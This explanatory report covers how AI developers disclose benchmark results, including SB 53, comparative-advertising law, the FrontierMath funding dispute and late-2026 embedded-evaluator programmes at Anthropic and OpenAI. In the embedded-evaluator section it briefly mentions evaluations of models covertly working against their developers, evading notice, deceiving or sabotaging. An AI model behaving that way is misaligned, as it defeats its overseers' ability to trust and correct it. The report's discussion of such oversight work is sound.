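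California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and these larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

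| Text | Force | Whom it covers | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Anyone who runs automated benchmarks | Statistical analysis, shared data, qualified claims |
| International Network's guidance | Voluntary | Outside evaluators | Same grading for all models, a record of changes |
| STREAM | Voluntary | Developers reporting chemical and biological tests | A detailed account of each test |
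| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but linked to binding law | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Valid, reproducible tests, reported to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Binding | Developers of very large models | A public report, with risk assessments from the largest companies |

### Does any law cover claims of superiority?

None of these five texts requires a company to support a claim that its model is better than a rival's. A developer could comply with SB 53 and still advertise the best of 20 coding scores beside an old result for its competitor, since a coding score is usually unrelated to catastrophic risk.

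General advertising law does apply. In the United States, companies need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and competitors can sue over false or misleading advertising. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission enforced the reasonable-basis requirement against Workado, an AI company that had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had put its accuracy on general text at 53%.

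The European Union's directive on comparative advertising fits launch tables more closely. It requires a company that compares its product with a competitor's to compare features that are relevant, representative and verifiable. In 2006, in a case between the supermarkets Lidl and Colruyt, the EU's Court of Justice held that an advertiser who leaves the details of a price comparison out of an advertisement must tell readers where they can easily find them. A launch table that names rival models appears to be the same kind of advertising, so a footnote reading "internal testing" may not be enough.

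Regulators and competitors mostly enforce these laws by bringing a case after a company has published a score. To show that a true score is misleading, they may need to know how many variants the company tested or which tasks it excluded. If the company never published this information, a case is hard to start.

### One claim, rewritten

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports that GPT-5 beat o3 at building the visible part of websites "70% of the time in internal testing". A reader can't tell who judged the websites, how many they compared or how they treated ties. Suppose GPT-5 won 126 of 200 comparisons, lost 54 and tied 20. Its win rate would be 70% if ties are left out, 68% if each tie counts as half a win, and 63% if each tie counts as a loss.

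A full disclosure for a similar claim might read as follows, with invented models and numbers:

> From 5 to 9 July 2027, three web developers compared websites that Model B (version of 1 July) and Model A (version of 12 January) had built from the same 200 prompts. They did not know which model had built which site. A majority preferred B's site for 126 prompts and A's for 54, and the other 20 were ties. Excluding ties, B won 70% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). Our staff wrote the prompts in June 2027, after both models' training cutoffs (March 2027 for B and September 2026 for A). Both models ran in version 2.0 of our public harness at high effort, with one attempt per prompt, a limit of 30,000 tokens and no web access. We dropped another six prompts because of server errors. Before this test, we compared four variants of B on different prompts and chose the best.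 We have not tested other companies' models. We are publishing ten prompts, chosen at random, with both sites and all the votes.

The company can keep the short claim in its launch post and link to this text. The longer version also makes clear that the claim is only about three people's preferences between two models from the same company.

### Reasons for withholding

Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep an item private, but they can usually publish part of it.

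Publishing test questions spoils them for later models, but a single example gives away little and can show readers what the test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether it tested recall of facts or planning. An example with the dangerous details removed would have helped. Developers can also publish per-task results under neutral labels such as "task 17", keeping each task's label the same across models. Readers can then make paired comparisons, which a total score doesn't allow, without seeing any questions. Developers can also let an outside body hold the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle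 both images and text.

A harness may contain trade secrets, such as prompts that took months to write. The developer can keep the prompts' wording private and still publish the tools, the limits and a second score from a public harness, so that readers can see how much the private one contributes. For unreleased variants, it is enough to publish the number tested and the spread of their scores. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the reports it requires, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Developers could likewise give a reason for every blank in a launch table.

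Publishing the details of a test on dangerous biology could help somebody cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the report. Misuse is rarely a reason to withhold details of an ordinary coding or mathematics test.

Two models that attempt 500 tasks five times each produce 5,000 transcripts, and someone may have to check them for private data. To reduce that work, the developer could publish only the 500 transcripts from 50 of the tasks. An outsider should pick those tasks at random after the run, so that the developer can't choose the most flattering ones. Publishing the model version, temperature and token limit takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator had to set or record them to run the test.

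## Who ran the test, who paid and who can withhold results

A developer can publish every detail of a test and still have paid for the questions, picked the evaluator or held back an unwelcome report until after the launch. None of this makes a score wrong, but it affects how much weight the score deserves when the developer's own model comes out ahead. Five questions uncover most of these conflicts of interest:

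1. Who chose the test? A developer that chooses it can pick one that suits its model.
2. Who had access to the questions and answers beforehand?
3. Who paid for the benchmark, the evaluator's time and the computing?
4. Who ran the model? Even honest testers can get different scores in the same harness, as CAIS and OpenAI did with GPT-5.4.
5. Who could delay the report, redact it or stop it?

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

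Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, when the previous best was 2.0%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the more than 60 mathematicians who had helped write the problems still didn't know about OpenAI's involvement.

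Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025) that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

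Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and received permission before the o3 announcement. It then named OpenAI in its paper, but didn't say who owned the problems or who could read them.

OpenAI's contract did allow Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, so it doesn't explain why many of them weren't told. One of the contractors wrote in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that most of them had assumed the problems and answers would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

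None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that ruled this out. But the contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation, meaning to check a model's progress during development. A developer that compares several versions on FrontierMath and keeps the best one benefits from best-of-N selection even if it never trains on the problems.

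The 50 withheld solutions are a weak safeguard. If a model scores 25% on the other 250 problems, the standard error of the gap between the two sets is about 6.7 points, so the model would have to score about 13 points lower on those 50 before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI also receives the text of those 50 problems, and developers can train a model on problems without having the solutions.

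Some FrontierMath comparisons are still useful despite unequal access. OpenAI's access could explain a narrow win by its model over Anthropic's, but a win by Anthropic's model is more convincing because OpenAI owned the problems.

Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. This addresses the secrecy but not the unequal access. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, and a benchmark of this quality is expensive, so without OpenAI's money it might have been smaller or not built at all. However, a sponsor can pay for the problems without receiving the solutions.

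### When the customers are on the leaderboard

Through its paid service, AI Evaluations, Arena sells AI companies and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Some of the buyers are therefore companies whose models Arena ranks. By June 2026 the service had brought Arena's annualised revenue to $100 million, more than three times the December figure, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

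Arena says it evaluates models free of charge if they are ready for public release, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But a company that does pay can learn which kinds of prompt its model loses on and fix those weaknesses before the next release. Arena could therefore rate two developers' models in the same way even though only one developer could afford this preparation.

Arena's chief executive acknowledges that its revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring. A large customer that disliked a change in Arena's rules could therefore cut its spending quickly without breaking a contract. There is no sign in the revenue figures that this has influenced a rating. Arena could publish the share of its revenue that comes from its largest customers, which would make the risk easier to judge, and could keep the staff who sell evaluations away from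 decisions about the leaderboard.

Readers should ask the same of Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's launch table included an Intelligence Index score for Astra, so someone ran the tests before the public could use the model. It matters whether OpenAI or Artificial Analysis ran them, who paid, and whether the score would have been published if OpenAI had disliked it.

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its funding comes from donations, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. These can be worth a lot, since a single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $26,000 and $50,000. METR could pay for such a run itself, but a university group that relied on free tokens might have to stop testing if a developer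 withdrew them.

### The embedded evaluators of late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators of this kind work inside the company and can examine models and records the public never sees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions.

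On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

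A British parliamentary committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), declined to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of effective research methods could help its rivals, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

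It is disputed whether METR is independent enough for that, and Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would exclude people with such ties, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The second objection is stronger for readers of a published report, because they can allow for social ties that METR discloses but can't see whether an evaluator left something out to keep its access.

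OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research and METR, which test models for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Limits on publication |
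|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Redactions, and restrictions on what employees say in discussions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Redactions and possible delay |
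| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Redactions, and no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Redactions and possible delay; the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest statement of terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

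Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, which don't let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

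Critics object that this is much less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce agrees with the critics about the facts and writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

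### Safety reports are not product comparisons

None of these announced assignments involves comparing a developer's model with its rivals. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to measuring capability. White's letter cites METR's finding that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That finding compares one company's progress in two periods, so a customer can't use it to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

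Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI commissioned outside assessments that included METR's time horizon, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their releases. Time horizons can be compared across companies if the models were given the same tasks. By contrast, an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage, listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, compared it only with other OpenAI models.

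One reason independent comparisons of unreleased models are scarce may be that evaluators depend on developers for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and approved which private information it could disclose. METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relations with the companies shaped the process and that it avoided inviting comparisons between them. That was a reasonable concession for a report on shared risks, but it would defeat the purpose of a buyer's guide.

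Governments can get access to models without competing for customers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says that the American and British AI safety institutes and private groups tested o3. But OpenAI reports their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which leaves it much of the choice about what to disclose.

NIST's AI centre published a direct comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in September 2025. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre didn't need the company's permission. However, the centre belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. It is independent of DeepSeek and OpenAI but may not be neutral between China and the United States, so the five questions apply to governments too.

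### Before or after the launch?

An evaluator with early access can publish results on launch day, when most people form their opinion. ARC Prize did this with Astra. Its post gave the scores from both harnesses, so a careful journalist could have avoided the misleading comparison that spread that day. The same scores would have reached fewer people two weeks later.

Early tests can be rushed, though. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR had little time to test o3 before its release and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A short test can therefore be unfair to the new model, particularly if evaluators have had months to learn how to get the best results from the old one.

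The tested version may also differ from the released one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late for safety, because a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. A product comparison, however, needs the final version, and a result from an earlier one may mislead.

The developer's leverage is harder to measure, but even the power to delay reports can distort what readers see. Suppose five evaluators compare two equally good models, A and B, and each result is a coin toss. If A's developer can postpone the reports that favour B, readers on launch day will see an average of 2.5 reports, all favouring A, with a 97% chance of seeing at least one. Delaying all five reports equally would cause no bias.

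Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's published principles ask for time to fix problems before a report comes out. That makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a low score in mathematics puts nobody in danger. If the developer uses the delay to improve the model, the score will apply to a version that customers can't buy. The evaluator should then test the new version and publish both results.

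After a model's release, an evaluator can open an ordinary customer account, choose its own test and publish whenever it likes. The delay can be short, as LLMEval-Fair usually tested models within a week of release. The evaluator has to pay for the run, and the developer still receives the questions. But the developer has no agreement to revoke, and others can repeat the test on the same service. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

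For most product comparisons, the best arrangement is for the evaluator to publish a preliminary result at launch, then rerun part of the test through a customer account. If the rerun uses 100 tasks chosen at random from 500, and runs ordinarily disagree on 10% of them, the gap between the two results has a standard error of about 3 points. The rerun would reveal a 10-point drop but could easily miss a 3-point one.

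### Terms that would reduce the conflict

Payment should be fixed before the test and due whatever the result. A fund that several developers pay into would be even better, if none of them can choose which evaluator gets the money. The evaluator should publish the amount it receives, including free computing, and say what share of its income comes from companies it tests.

Each developer in a comparison should give the evaluator the same number of days of access and the same features. It should also promise access to its next two or three major releases, so that it can't punish a bad result by shutting the evaluator out of the next launch. The contract should forbid the developer from storing the questions or training on them, and nobody who builds a competing model should receive the answers.

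The contract needs a publication date that the developer can't move. Five working days with the draft is enough for the developer to point out factual errors. Redactions should cover only named categories, such as exploitable security flaws and trade secrets, and never the scores, the number of tasks or the names of the models compared. Every such contract should give the evaluator the right, which METR and Apollo have, to explain how redactions affected its conclusions. The evaluator should also be free to announce that a developer withdrew from a test, because otherwise a developer could avoid a poor result by leaving halfway.

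Someone outside the company should settle disputes. Transluce can appeal to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than being able to appeal only to a manager, but that committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. An arbitrator both sides agree on before the test would be more independent.

Evaluators can disclose all this through AEF-1, an existing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce will use it to document its working conditions. If a developer refuses the most important terms, especially the fixed date and the ban on redacting scores, the evaluator can still buy access on launch day and publish a week later.
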